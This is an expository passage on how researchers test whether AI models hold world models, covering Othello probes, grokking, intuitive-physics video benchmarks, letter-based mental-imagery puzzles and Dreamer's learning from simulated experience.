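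Inductive bias probes also gave worse results for Othello than ordinary probes had. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves was no better than an untrained one at treating equivalent positions alike in new tasks. When the researchers trained another type of network to output the whole board, the board was often wrong, but even then it frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves. These results are compatible with the successful edits, because a model can use the board to choose moves without using it when it learns something new.

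### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, according to what a model connects, and give evidence from inside models for each.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Evidence for it comes from features, which are directions in the space of activations, like "mine" and "yours" in Othello. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. A model has more features than neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. To separate the features, the researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

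When researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but a result from such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature does at normal strength.

State-of-the-world understanding connects these concepts into facts. Some facts stay the same, such as the bridge's location. When the bridge feature is active, later parts of the network can activate a feature for being in San Francisco. Other facts change while the model is running. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the state of the Othello board.

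Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. In a good example, a team led by Nanda trained a tiny transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The network soon got all its training sums right but still failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

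Nanda's team found that the network was turning numbers into angles on a circle, where wrapping around happens automatically. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score:

score(*c*) = the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over five values of *k*

For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1, and the total is 5. With *k* = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 would each score 0.998, almost the same as 13. Larger values of *k* separate neighbours better but give high scores to some answers further away, and only the right answer scores high for all five values.

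The researchers disabled either this circuit or everything else in the network at different points in training. The circuit had formed before the jump in accuracy, which came as the network lost its memorised answers. The change is much like replacing LOOK-UP with EQUATION, though for only one kind of sum.

This tiny network reaches the highest level even though it contains no information about bridges or board games. So the levels are more useful for describing how a model does a particular task than for ranking whole systems.

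Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish using a principle learned in training from finding a new one while solving a problem. They thought language models were weak at finding new principles, and cited the models' difficulty with ARC puzzles. Models now do much better on these puzzles, but high scores don't show whether anything like the addition circuit forms inside a model while it works out a new rule.

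### Many methods at once

A model can contain a good method for a task and still use others alongside it. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92 and another computes that it ends in 5, which together give 95. The Othello model also has rules that apply only to certain squares, and neurons that track how far the game has gone and make edge squares more likely late in the game. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare it to a large committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

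Researchers have found a circuit in a model that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions".

Memorised material and general methods also appear to depend partly on different weights. When Merullo and colleagues removed weights that seemed to matter only for particular inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

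People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. Whether or not people do this reliably, researchers who find a good circuit in a model can't conclude from that alone that it produced a particular answer, because models mix methods and another mechanism may have produced it.

### What a patchy world model supports

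If understanding requires the right internal representation, someone has to decide how accurate that representation must be. Requiring perfect accuracy seems too strict. Chen and colleagues note that scientists use frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents to understand real things, although philosophers disagree about whether the false parts of these idealizations contribute to the understanding.

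The kind of inaccuracy matters as well as the amount. The map of the London Underground gets distances wrong but correctly shows which stations are connected, so passengers can use it to plan a journey they have never made. The taxi models made mistakes about the connections. On a model-based account, then, the model trained on shortest routes does not understand Manhattan's street network, even though a probe can usually find the taxi's location. There is a much stronger case that the Othello model trained on random games understands the board, because its representation is accurate and editing it changes the model's moves correctly.

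On an ability-based account, impossible streets don't count against a model unless they affect what it can do. The model trained on shortest routes is very good at finding them, but the ability to find its way around Manhattan should also include recovering from a wrong turn, which it usually can't do. Similarly, the orbit model can predict where planets will be but not the forces on them. Measures like compression are useful on this account too, because they can help predict failures on tasks nobody has tried yet.

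Ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding could disagree about the Othello model late in the game. If the model found legal moves by a simpler method than tracking the board, and that method never failed, it would be just as able to make legal moves, but the case for saying that it understood the board would be weaker on a model-based account. Researchers could measure how often this happens by editing the model's internal representation of the board after each move of many games and reporting how often its next move changes as the rules require.

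## Testing whether a system understands physical events

Psychologists call people's everyday grasp of how objects behave intuitive physics. It includes knowing that a cup on a table is still there when someone walks in front of it. Researchers test AI systems for it in two main ways. They show a system possible and impossible events and compare its responses, or they have a video generator continue a scene and compare the result with footage of the real event.

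### Possible and impossible videos

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists show them events and time how long they look. In the violation-of-expectation method, babies see two similar scenes, one of which is physically impossible. If they look longer at the impossible one, it probably went against something they expected.

One of the things psychologists test this way is object permanence, the fact that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. Imagine four videos in which a screen rises in front of a patch of floor, hides it for a moment and drops again:

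| Before the screen rises | After it drops | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Yes |
| Ball | No ball | No |
| No ball | No ball | Yes |
| No ball | Ball | No |

Each beginning and each ending appears in one possible video and one impossible video. A system that reacts only to an empty floor will therefore react as strongly to the third video as to the second. To pick out the impossible videos, a system has to connect what was there at the beginning with what is there at the end.

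For AI systems, researchers usually replace looking time with prediction error, which they call surprise. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used it to test V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA has two neural networks. An encoder turns video frames into lists of numbers, and a predictor estimates the numbers for parts of the video that it hasn't received. Because V-JEPA predicts these numbers instead of pixels, it can ignore details that are nearly impossible to predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The test works like this:

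1. The encoder processes the first few frames, and the predictor estimates the numbers for the next ones.
2. The encoder processes the frames that actually come next.
3. The distance between the predicted and actual numbers is the surprise.
4. The researchers repeat this through both videos of a pair and count the one with more surprise as the model's choice for "impossible".

Suppose the model predicted only two numbers, 4 and 1, for the moment when the screen drops. If the frames with the ball give 4.2 and 0.9, the differences add up to 0.3. If the frames without it give 0.5 and 1.1, the differences add up to 3.6, so the model chooses the video in which the ball vanished.

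V-JEPA chose correctly for 98% of the video pairs in a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab, where guessing would give 50%. It had not been trained on any of these videos. Garrido and colleagues also tested untrained networks, because some benchmarks contain visual clues unrelated to physics. On GRASP's videos about whether objects have support, untrained networks averaged 58% and trained ones 98%. But on those about solidity, collisions and constant colour, training made no significant difference.

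V-JEPA's 66% on GRASP also depends on the settings. For each model and physical property, Garrido and colleagues used the number of past frames that gave the best score. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that V-JEPA got only 50.7% with one fixed setting throughout. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the 66% is best read as what V-JEPA can do with favourable settings.

### Surprise at colours and surprise at physics

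High prediction error shows that something was unexpected, but the cause can be unrelated to physics. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a useful control, in which an object in a simulated scene either jumps to a random position or suddenly changes colour. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) uses this control to compare the LeWorldModel system with a newer system, Fork-JEPA. In a simulation with two rooms, Fork-JEPA's surprise was 7.5 times as high for the jump as for the colour change. LeWorldModel's ratio was only 1.3, so its surprise at the jump is weak evidence that it had learned anything specific about motion.

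GRASP counts a colour change as a violation of intuitive physics, since balls don't turn from red to blue by themselves, while the control test treats it as only a change of appearance. Anyone who claims that a system "understands objects" therefore has to say whether that includes expecting an object's colour to stay constant.

### A harder test, with people for comparison

V-JEPA had scored close to the maximum on IntPhys, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder version, *IntPhys 2*. Its 1,416 videos have realistic lighting and backgrounds, the camera often moves, and objects stay hidden for longer. The videos test whether a system expects objects to continue to exist, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through each other.

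| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People (majority of three) | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The main-set scores are biased upward because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. They ran the held-out set only once. That set has 344 videos, so a random guesser's score would have a standard deviation of at least 2.7 percentage points, and 56.4% is not far above chance.

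Low scores on IntPhys 2 may partly reflect poor memory. The video models process only a few frames at a time, often 16, and a model that has lost track of a ball can't register surprise when the ball fails to reappear. Results also depend on which of a model's layers researchers use to measure surprise. According to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), surprise detects impossible events best when measured in the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder rather than the last ones.

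But a different method also found little evidence of understanding. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that linear probes on a version of V-JEPA 2 classified IntPhys 2 events as possible or impossible with only about 58% accuracy. Similar probes classified which of four appearances a scene had with about 98% accuracy. Probes can miss information, but on a model-based account there is so far little reason to say V-JEPA 2 understands the events in these videos.

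### Comparing generated video with real footage

A more direct way to test a video generator is to have it predict what happens next. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice with three cameras. In the resulting benchmark, Physics-IQ, a model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description. It then generates the next five seconds.

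The scoring software marks the pixels where something moves in the real video and in the generated one. It divides the number of pixels marked in both by the number marked in either. If the real motion covers 100 pixels, the generated motion covers 80 and they share 60, the result is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60), or 0.5. Other measures compare when things move, how much they move and how closely the pixels match. Two real recordings of the same experiment differ slightly, so the software scales the total to give the second real recording 100 points.

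The best of the eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most realistic. When the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same experiment, it identified Sora's as the generated one only 55.6% of the time, compared with 86.9% for one version of Google's Lumiere. Runway Gen 3's videos also looked realistic, but when it was given a video of a burning match being lowered into water, it generated a continuation in which a candle appears and the match lights it.

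These cases show that a realistic video can be physically wrong. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across the eight models (*r* = −0.46, *p* = 0.249). That is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models even a correlation of 0.7 would not be significant. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a mistake about physics.

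*PVBench* (2026) compared six newer models using different measures, and again some of the models with the best-looking videos ranked lower on physics. So the gap between appearance and physical accuracy remains, though better measurement could still show that the two tend to improve together.

### Corrected questions and the 2026 scores

In 2026, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues checked the benchmark and published a corrected version, *Physics-IQ Verified*. They found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos. One described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, when the brush was rotating and the platform was still. They also found movement unrelated to the experiment in 59 videos, some of which also had unclear descriptions. After the corrections, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among the six models tested.

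The corrections also included clearer instructions to keep the camera still, which raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5. But with the old descriptions, Sora 2 had scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release, and only 16.0 by December. The product's name had not changed, so a claim about "Sora 2" should include the test date.

The table shows scores on the corrected version for models that receive one frame and a description. Most of the scores come from *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026). The top score comes from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), in which the Awomo-WM Team reports results for its own model.

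| Model | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a "physical registry" | 43.6 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

The physical registry is an extra part of the network that holds a forecast of how the scene will change. The forecast comes from a frozen model of the V-JEPA type. Also using the registry to choose the most promising of ten attempts raised the score to 45.8. In a separate experiment the method reached 51.2, but the model had trained on videos of the same experiments used in the test. The training videos came from the centre camera and the test videos from the side cameras. That score is useful for comparing training methods, but it doesn't show how well the model handles unfamiliar events.

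Models do better when they receive the full three seconds, because the video then shows how fast things are already moving. Cosmos 3 Super scores 48.0 in this setting. These scores can't be read as the percentage of physics a model understands, because even someone who knows exactly how the dominoes will fall could not draw the video accurately enough to score 100. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison.

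### When a blurred video scores higher

An event can have more than one likely outcome, but Physics-IQ compares each generated video with a single recording. *What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) shows that this can reward bad predictions. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre to the left or one metre to the right. A generator that shows each outcome half the time is exactly right half the time and two metres off the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2, or 2. A generator that always shows the ball in the middle, which never happens, is one metre off every time, so it gets a better score of 1.

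The measures based on motion can reward a generator for showing a still scene. If neither the real frame nor the generated frame contains movement, the software counts a perfect match, which scores 1. Suppose an object has a 70% chance of moving, and a generator that shows it moving can expect an overlap of 0.3 when it does. Showing movement then scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, while showing a still scene scores 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

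A video generator can score higher on a physics benchmark even as its videos get worse. Li and Wang had CogVideoX remove noise in two steps instead of the usual 50. The videos became blurred and objects often stopped moving too soon, but the model's score on the original Physics-IQ benchmark rose from 30.1 to 35.6.

Their solution is to generate two videos, take their average distance to the recording, and subtract half the distance between them. In the ball example, using plain distance instead of squared distance, both generators are one metre off on average. The varied generator's two balls are also one metre apart on average, so it scores 1 − ½ = 0.5. The generator that always shows the middle scores 1 − 0 = 1, which is worse. On this kind of score, two-step videos did worse than the usual ones for all five models Li and Wang tested. Physics-IQ Verified still uses one recording for each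 test, so small differences in the table above may not reflect better physics.

### New tasks and nearby examples

In 2025 Wiedemer and colleagues argued in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that Google's Veo 3 could do many visual tasks zero-shot, meaning without special training or practice examples. Given a picture and an instruction, it could generate a video that outlined objects or showed how someone might use a tool.

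In *How far is video generation from world model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated objects that moved and collided. The generators did very well on events within the range of their training data but failed outside it, where they tended to copy the closest training example. Which example was closest depended most on colour, then size, speed and shape. For example, a generator trained only on red balls and blue squares might turn a blue ball into a square. Similarly, when Motamed and colleagues gave Lumiere a video of a red pool table, it immediately turned the table green.

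Both findings can be right. A model trained on an enormous range of videos has seen something similar to most requests, so even a task it wasn't specifically trained for may resemble its training data. To tell the two explanations apart, testers need events whose closest familiar example has a different outcome. In the case of the dominoes interrupted by a duck, a model that copies the usual video will show the whole row falling.

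### Watching and acting

Some people think a model can't learn to understand physical events from video alone, however much it watches. It can't intervene, for example by moving a barometer's needle to see whether the weather changes, so it may be unable to tell causes from coincidences. Motamed and colleagues describe the opposing argument, that a model can't keep predicting the next frame well unless it has learned how things move. They consider the question open.

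Researchers can use robots to test whether a system understands physical events, because they know what a robot did as well as what its camera recorded. The Awomo-WM Team made a version of StrucPhysVideo that predicts video from one head-camera image and the commands sent to the robot's two arms. On 5,000 clips, the paths of the predicted grippers scored 0.833 out of 1 for agreement with the real ones, compared with 0.790 for another model, DreamDojo. A separate AI model rated how plausibly the robots handled objects in the predicted videos, giving StrucPhysVideo 3.47 out of 5 and DreamDojo 3.37.

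The test shows that the model can follow commands, but most of its training and test clips came from two releases of the same robot dataset. In a harder test, a real robot would carry out several different commands from the same starting position, and the model would have to predict each result from one picture of that position.

### LeCun's argument about text

Yann LeCun, who proposed the design behind V-JEPA and helped write the 2025 study of it, has long argued that a system can't learn to understand the physical world by predicting text. People learn most of what they know about objects by seeing and handling them, and rarely write it down because everyone knows it. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model's training text contains.

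In a 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Chatbots can now easily say what happens to the object, which counts against this version of the argument. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many chatbots have also trained on pictures, and the example became famous enough to appear in training text.

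The first results with video seemed to support LeCun more than later ones do. Garrido and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which are multimodal language models that accept pictures or video as well as text. Both did little better than untrained networks at identifying which of two videos was impossible, though Garrido and colleagues warned that this didn't prove such models could never learn intuitive physics. On IntPhys 2, a harder test, learning to predict video has not yet given V-JEPA 2 a clear advantage. It scores almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the held-out set, and Gemini leads by 64% to 54% on the easiest videos. Gemini's training also includes more than text, so its scores are weak evidence of what models can learn from text alone.

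If LeCun is right, language models should keep misjudging new physical events that small children would judge correctly, while models trained to predict video, as V-JEPA is, should do better. His critics would expect multimodal language models to approach human scores as they improve, without V-JEPA's kind of training. The held-out set of IntPhys 2 is a good test of these predictions because its answers are private and models can be scored only through Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*. A multimodal language model that reached 90% there while the V-JEPA family remained near 60% would be strong evidence against LeCun's prediction, and the reverse result would be strong evidence for it.

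## Testing mental imagery and simulation

Nobody can see another person's mental images, so psychologists test for imagery indirectly, by setting problems that seem to require a mental picture. The best language models now beat the average person on one well-known such problem, even though they receive and produce only text. Simulation is easier to study in some AI agents, because engineers build the agent's world model and know when the agent runs it.

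### An umbrella made of two letters

Imagine a capital D and turn it 90 degrees to the left, so that its flat side is at the bottom. Now put a capital J underneath. The result looks like an umbrella.

In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (1989), Finke, Pinker and Farah read this puzzle and five others to 12 students, who imagined each step with their eyes closed. After each step, the students guessed what the final object would be, and they later drew what they had imagined. The drawings showed that 11 students had put the umbrella together correctly. Ten of those students had recognised it. The other puzzles were harder, and across all six, students recognised the object in 48% of the attempts in which they had put it together correctly.

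The students don't seem to have guessed the answers from the words. Nobody named the right object after the first step. Only three guesses were right after the second step, all for an hourglass that needed one more turn. In an earlier experiment with similar puzzles, students who had built the wrong figure never named the intended object.

Finke and colleagues were responding to a 1985 study by Chambers and Reisberg, which used a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. People who had noticed only one animal could not find the other in their memory of the drawing, but could once they had drawn the figure on paper. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image comes with a fixed interpretation. The umbrella counts against this. Students began with "a D with a J below it", and nothing in the meaning of the two letters suggests an umbrella, so they must have had information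 about the shapes.

Finke and colleagues illustrate the difference with two machines that point cameras at a checkerboard. Both store the label "X" when the checkers form an X. One machine also keeps its record of the light and dark squares, while the other deletes it. If someone later asks whether the checkers formed a tilted plus sign, only the machine with the record can answer. Like that machine, the students could recognize a shape they had not already labeled. The philosopher Peter Slezak questioned the experiments' methods in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, so not everyone accepted that they had refuted Chambers and Reisberg.

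### Pictures or descriptions

The umbrella puzzle is part of a longer dispute about what mental images are made of. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn defended the pictorial view, which holds that an image is like a pattern on an inner display. Parts of the pattern stand for parts of the object, and distances in the pattern correspond to distances in the object. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) set out an early theory of this kind. Zenon Pylyshyn defended the propositional view, which holds that the mind works with descriptions, such as "the curve is above the line", even though people may feel that they are looking at a picture.

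Some of the best-known evidence that mental images are like pictures comes from response times. In 1971 Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional object from different angles. Response times increased linearly with the angle between the two views, as if people were rotating an image at a steady speed. People also take longer to move their attention between points that are further apart in an imagined scene. Pylyshyn replied that people know how long it takes to look across a real scene and reproduce those times when asked to imagine it. He pointed out that distance stops affecting response times when people don't expect it to matter in the situation they are imagining.

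The umbrella puzzle shows only that an image contains geometry, and descriptions can contain geometry too. "A vertical line runs from (0, 0) to (0, −3)" is a description, and a program with enough statements like it could recognise an umbrella. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that images are only labels, and weaker evidence against Pylyshyn's view. Many people took it as evidence for pictures because it is hard to see how anyone could get from the words to the umbrella without looking at something.

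### Language models take the letter test

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models 12 of the original puzzles and 48 new ones they wrote themselves. In one new puzzle, two lowercase o's touch side by side, a third sits on top of them, and a lowercase v goes underneath. Acceptable answers include ice cream, balloons and a bouquet of flowers.

One hundred people recruited online each solved 15 of the 60 puzzles. They listened to recorded instructions, which named letters in the style of "B, as in Bravo", and were not allowed to draw. The models received the instructions as text. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference between model and people at least as large as the one observed, if there were no real difference.

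| Test-taker | Mean score out of 5 | *p*, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 | 0.0004 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | below 0.0001 |
| o3 | 3.13 | 0.0067 |
| People | 2.85 | – |
| o3, generating images | 2.77 | 0.673 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 | not reported |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 | not reported |

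McCarty and Morales made 18 comparisons, so they lowered the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.0028 (0.05 divided by 18) to allow for lucky results. The results for GPT-5, o3-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro meet this threshold. The paper also lists o3 among the models that beat people, but o3's result misses the threshold.

Even these *p*-values are probably too small. The calculation seems to treat every answer as independent, but each person gave 15 answers and some models answered the same puzzles in several runs. Gemini's lead of 0.80 points is large enough that it would probably still be statistically significant in a calculation that accounted for this.

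The scores also depend on how people graded the answers. McCarty and Morales recruited 376 other people, who saw a drawing of the intended figure and rated how well each answer described it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These graders gave high marks to answers like "bd" for a figure made of a b and a d, which missed the point of the puzzle. The researchers therefore graded every answer themselves too, and averaged the two grades. This corrected for answers like "bd", but half of each score came from the researchers, who knew the intended answer and might have undervalued good alternatives.

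Because the lowest grade is 1, the human mean of 2.85 is less than halfway up the scale. People said some version of "I don't know" 54 times, whereas the models always gave an answer. Even if each of those replies got the lowest grade, leaving them out would raise the human mean to only about 2.92, so the models' guessing doesn't explain their lead.

Memorization is also an unlikely explanation. The 12 older puzzles may have been in the training data, but the 48 new ones had never been published, and no model solved all of the older ones.

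### What an answer in text shows about imagery

McCarty and Morales think the best models used language to solve the puzzles, which would support Pylyshyn's view that the task doesn't need pictures. The models received no images during the test. GPT-5's score rose as it was allowed to write more reasoning, from 2.04 at the minimal setting to 2.53, 2.97 and 3.35 at the highest. When o3 generated a picture at each step, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77, which was statistically significant at the corrected threshold for that comparison.

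This last drop in o3's score may reflect the quality of the image tool more than the usefulness of pictures. If the tool puts the J in the wrong place, o3 has to reason from a wrong picture, and a person with an unreliable sketch might also do worse than one with no sketch.

A bigger problem is that the models that beat people were trained on pictures as well as text, so their success can't show that text alone is enough to learn the task. Some of the open models in the study, such as DeepSeek R1, were trained on text alone, and none of the open models reached the human average. But the open models were also weaker in other ways, so their lower scores don't show that pictures are necessary.

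*A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) made a better comparison, testing two models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, against the text-only version of each from before its training on pictures. The models had to count the rectangles and trapeziums that a short computer program would draw. The program listed the coordinates of every line in shuffled order, so the models had to work out which lines belonged together and what angles they made.

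Both models did well when given the finished drawing but much worse when given only the program. With only the program, their training on pictures gave them essentially no advantage over the text-only versions, and probes found no more information about the shapes in their activations than in those of the text-only versions. The test covered only older open models and one artificial task, but it shows that a model can learn to interpret pictures without applying that learning to text.

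Singh and colleagues then trained a smaller Qwen model so that its activations when given the program were like those when it saw the drawing. They didn't mention counting during this training. Afterwards the model usually counted better from the program, even when there were up to eight shapes and it had trained on no more than four. This is much closer to forming a mental image from a description, because the model's activations resemble its own response to a picture.

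A text answer doesn't reveal whether GPT-5 or Gemini does anything similar. The Othello network also received only a list of moves, yet it built a representation of the board. Researchers could look for a similar representation in an open model that does well on the letter puzzles. They could train probes to find the position of each stroke, then edit the activations so that the D is represented the wrong way up before the J is added. If the model then stops answering "umbrella", it was using a representation of the layout. Researchers would need further evidence to show that this representation was picture-like and not a list of coordinates.

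These questions matter less on an ability-based account, which treats mental imagery as the ability to combine and rotate described shapes and recognise the result. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro has more mental imagery than the average person, at least for shapes made of letters. The definition used here requires picture-like content, and the model's score does not show whether it has any.

### People who report no mental images

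Aphantasia, which affects 1% to 4% of people, gives another reason to doubt that the letter task requires a conscious picture. According to McCarty and Morales, earlier studies found that people with aphantasia do almost as well as others on tasks that supposedly need imagery. In a 2024 study by Kay and colleagues, they were slower but more accurate than other people at mental rotation. Many say they use verbal strategies.

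All 100 people in the letter study also completed a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images are. One person had the lowest possible score, which qualifies as aphantasia, and came fifth on the letter puzzles. The seven people with the most vivid imagery ranged from 18th to 94th. Overall, people with more vivid imagery did slightly worse (*r* = −0.17), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

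One person with aphantasia is very little evidence, and the questionnaire relies on self-reports. The person may also have had unconscious images or used spatial imagery, which covers the arrangement of things, rather than object imagery, which includes colour and detail. Bainbridge and colleagues found that people with aphantasia who drew a scene from memory had trouble with its objects but not with their positions. The letter task depends mainly on positions, so spatial imagery might be enough for it.

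These explanations disagree about what happens in the mind, but they all imply that someone can solve the puzzles without being aware of a mental picture. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of conscious imagery even in a person, and it is unlikely to be stronger evidence in a language model.

### Puzzles that begin with a picture

The best models do much worse on other tests. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) used 40 problems like Shepard and Metzler's. Each problem shows a stack of cubes and three other stacks, and the task is to pick the one of the three that could not be a rotation of the first. Guessing would give 33%. GPT-5.2 scored 50%, compared with about 79% for people in an earlier study.

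The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a tool that rotated the stacks on command and returned pictures of the result, so the model no longer had to imagine the turns. It still scored only 50% to 62.5% over ten runs. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored between 45% and 52%. But when GPT-5.2 could use a command that put all the stacks in the same standard position, it scored 85% to 97.5%. It could compare two stacks once they were lined up, so its trouble seems to have been working out how to line them up.

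A simpler test supports this. GPT-5.2 was shown two pictures of an object, before and after a 15-degree turn, and named the right direction for only one of six turns. Hayashi and Hirata call the problem "functional aphantasia" and stress that the term is a metaphor. The metaphor is misleading, because people with aphantasia do well at mental rotation. A model that can't tell which way an object has turned has a problem with perception, which is more basic than any problem with imagination.

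*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that take several steps, because many in earlier benchmarks such as *Hyperphantasia* (2025) need only one. It has five kinds of puzzle, at five levels of difficulty. In one, Rush Hour, the test-taker has to move parked cars out of the way so that a red car can leave. At the hardest level, every model scored at or below chance, partly because the models stopped too early.

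Versions of Gemini that could draw pictures as they reasoned often did worse than versions that wrote only text, partly because they drew bad pictures. Replacing these with correct ones helped a great deal on a puzzle about fitting shapes together, but on most of the other puzzles the models still failed to make good use of the pictures.

Five doctoral students solved more than 60% of the hardest Rush Hour puzzles. Two were the study's first authors and already knew the task, so the figure measures what practised people can do, not average performance.

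These results seem to contradict the letter study, but another experiment by Zeller and colleagues helps reconcile them. They rewrote the Rush Hour puzzles as text, giving the position, size and direction of each car in numbers. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well on this version as people had done with the pictures. The models could plan the moves when they didn't have to extract the layout from an image. The letter puzzles are also in text, and they use shapes described many times in training text. A model can therefore do well on the letters and badly on the cubes even if its ability to imagine is the same in both tests.

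As with ConceptARC, a low score on picture puzzles may partly reflect poor vision, so testers should use both versions of each puzzle, as Singh and Zeller did. Even a perfect score on both would not show that the model had formed an image, because it might have turned the picture into coordinates and calculated the answer.

### How Dreamer learns from simulated experience

Engineers use "imagination" in a narrower sense, to mean an agent's learning from events that its own world model generates. The best-known example is Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. Collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft takes a long series of steps, such as making a pickaxe, and a later version of Dreamer learned to do it without watching people play.

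Dreamer has a world model and two further networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. They learn in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, which may be a game, and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. The world model trains on these records. It learns to compress each observation into a list of numbers, called a state, and to predict the next state and reward from the current state and an action.
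3. The agent takes a state from its records as a starting point. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts what follows, and the actor chooses again. This typically continues for about 15 steps without any contact with the real environment.
4. The critic learns to estimate rewards from these simulated sequences, and the actor learns to prefer actions that led to more reward than the critic expected.
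5. The agent returns to the real environment with its improved actor and collects new records.

Here is a made-up example of steps 3 and 4, shortened to three actions. A character in a game stands near a gap. In the simulated sequence it runs, jumps and lands on a coin, and the world model predicts rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The critic estimates that the final state is worth another 2. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the sequence is worth

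0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 2 = 2.27.

If the critic had predicted only 1.5 from the starting point, training makes these actions more likely when the character is next in a similar position. The character gets better at crossing the gap, even though it made no jumps in the real game during this training.

### Comparing Dreamer with human simulation

Step 3 is a clear case of simulation. We know this because engineers wrote the software that does it, whereas with a language model we would have to infer it from a score. It isn't mental imagery, though. The simulated sequence consists of compressed states, which software can turn into pictures for people, but the actor doesn't use those pictures.

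People also learn from events they only imagine, as when a pianist goes over a difficult passage in their head. In both cases the practice is only as good as the world model. If Dreamer's world model wrongly predicts that the character can walk through a wall, the actor may learn to walk into walls, until new records from the real game correct the mistake.

The main difference is when the simulation happens. Someone about to pull the bottom plate from a stack imagines the fall and leaves the plate where it is. Dreamer simulates during training. When it acts, its actor chooses an action based on the current state, without running the world model forward to compare the alternatives. In this respect Dreamer is more like the pianist, who relies on earlier practice during the performance, than like the person with the plates.

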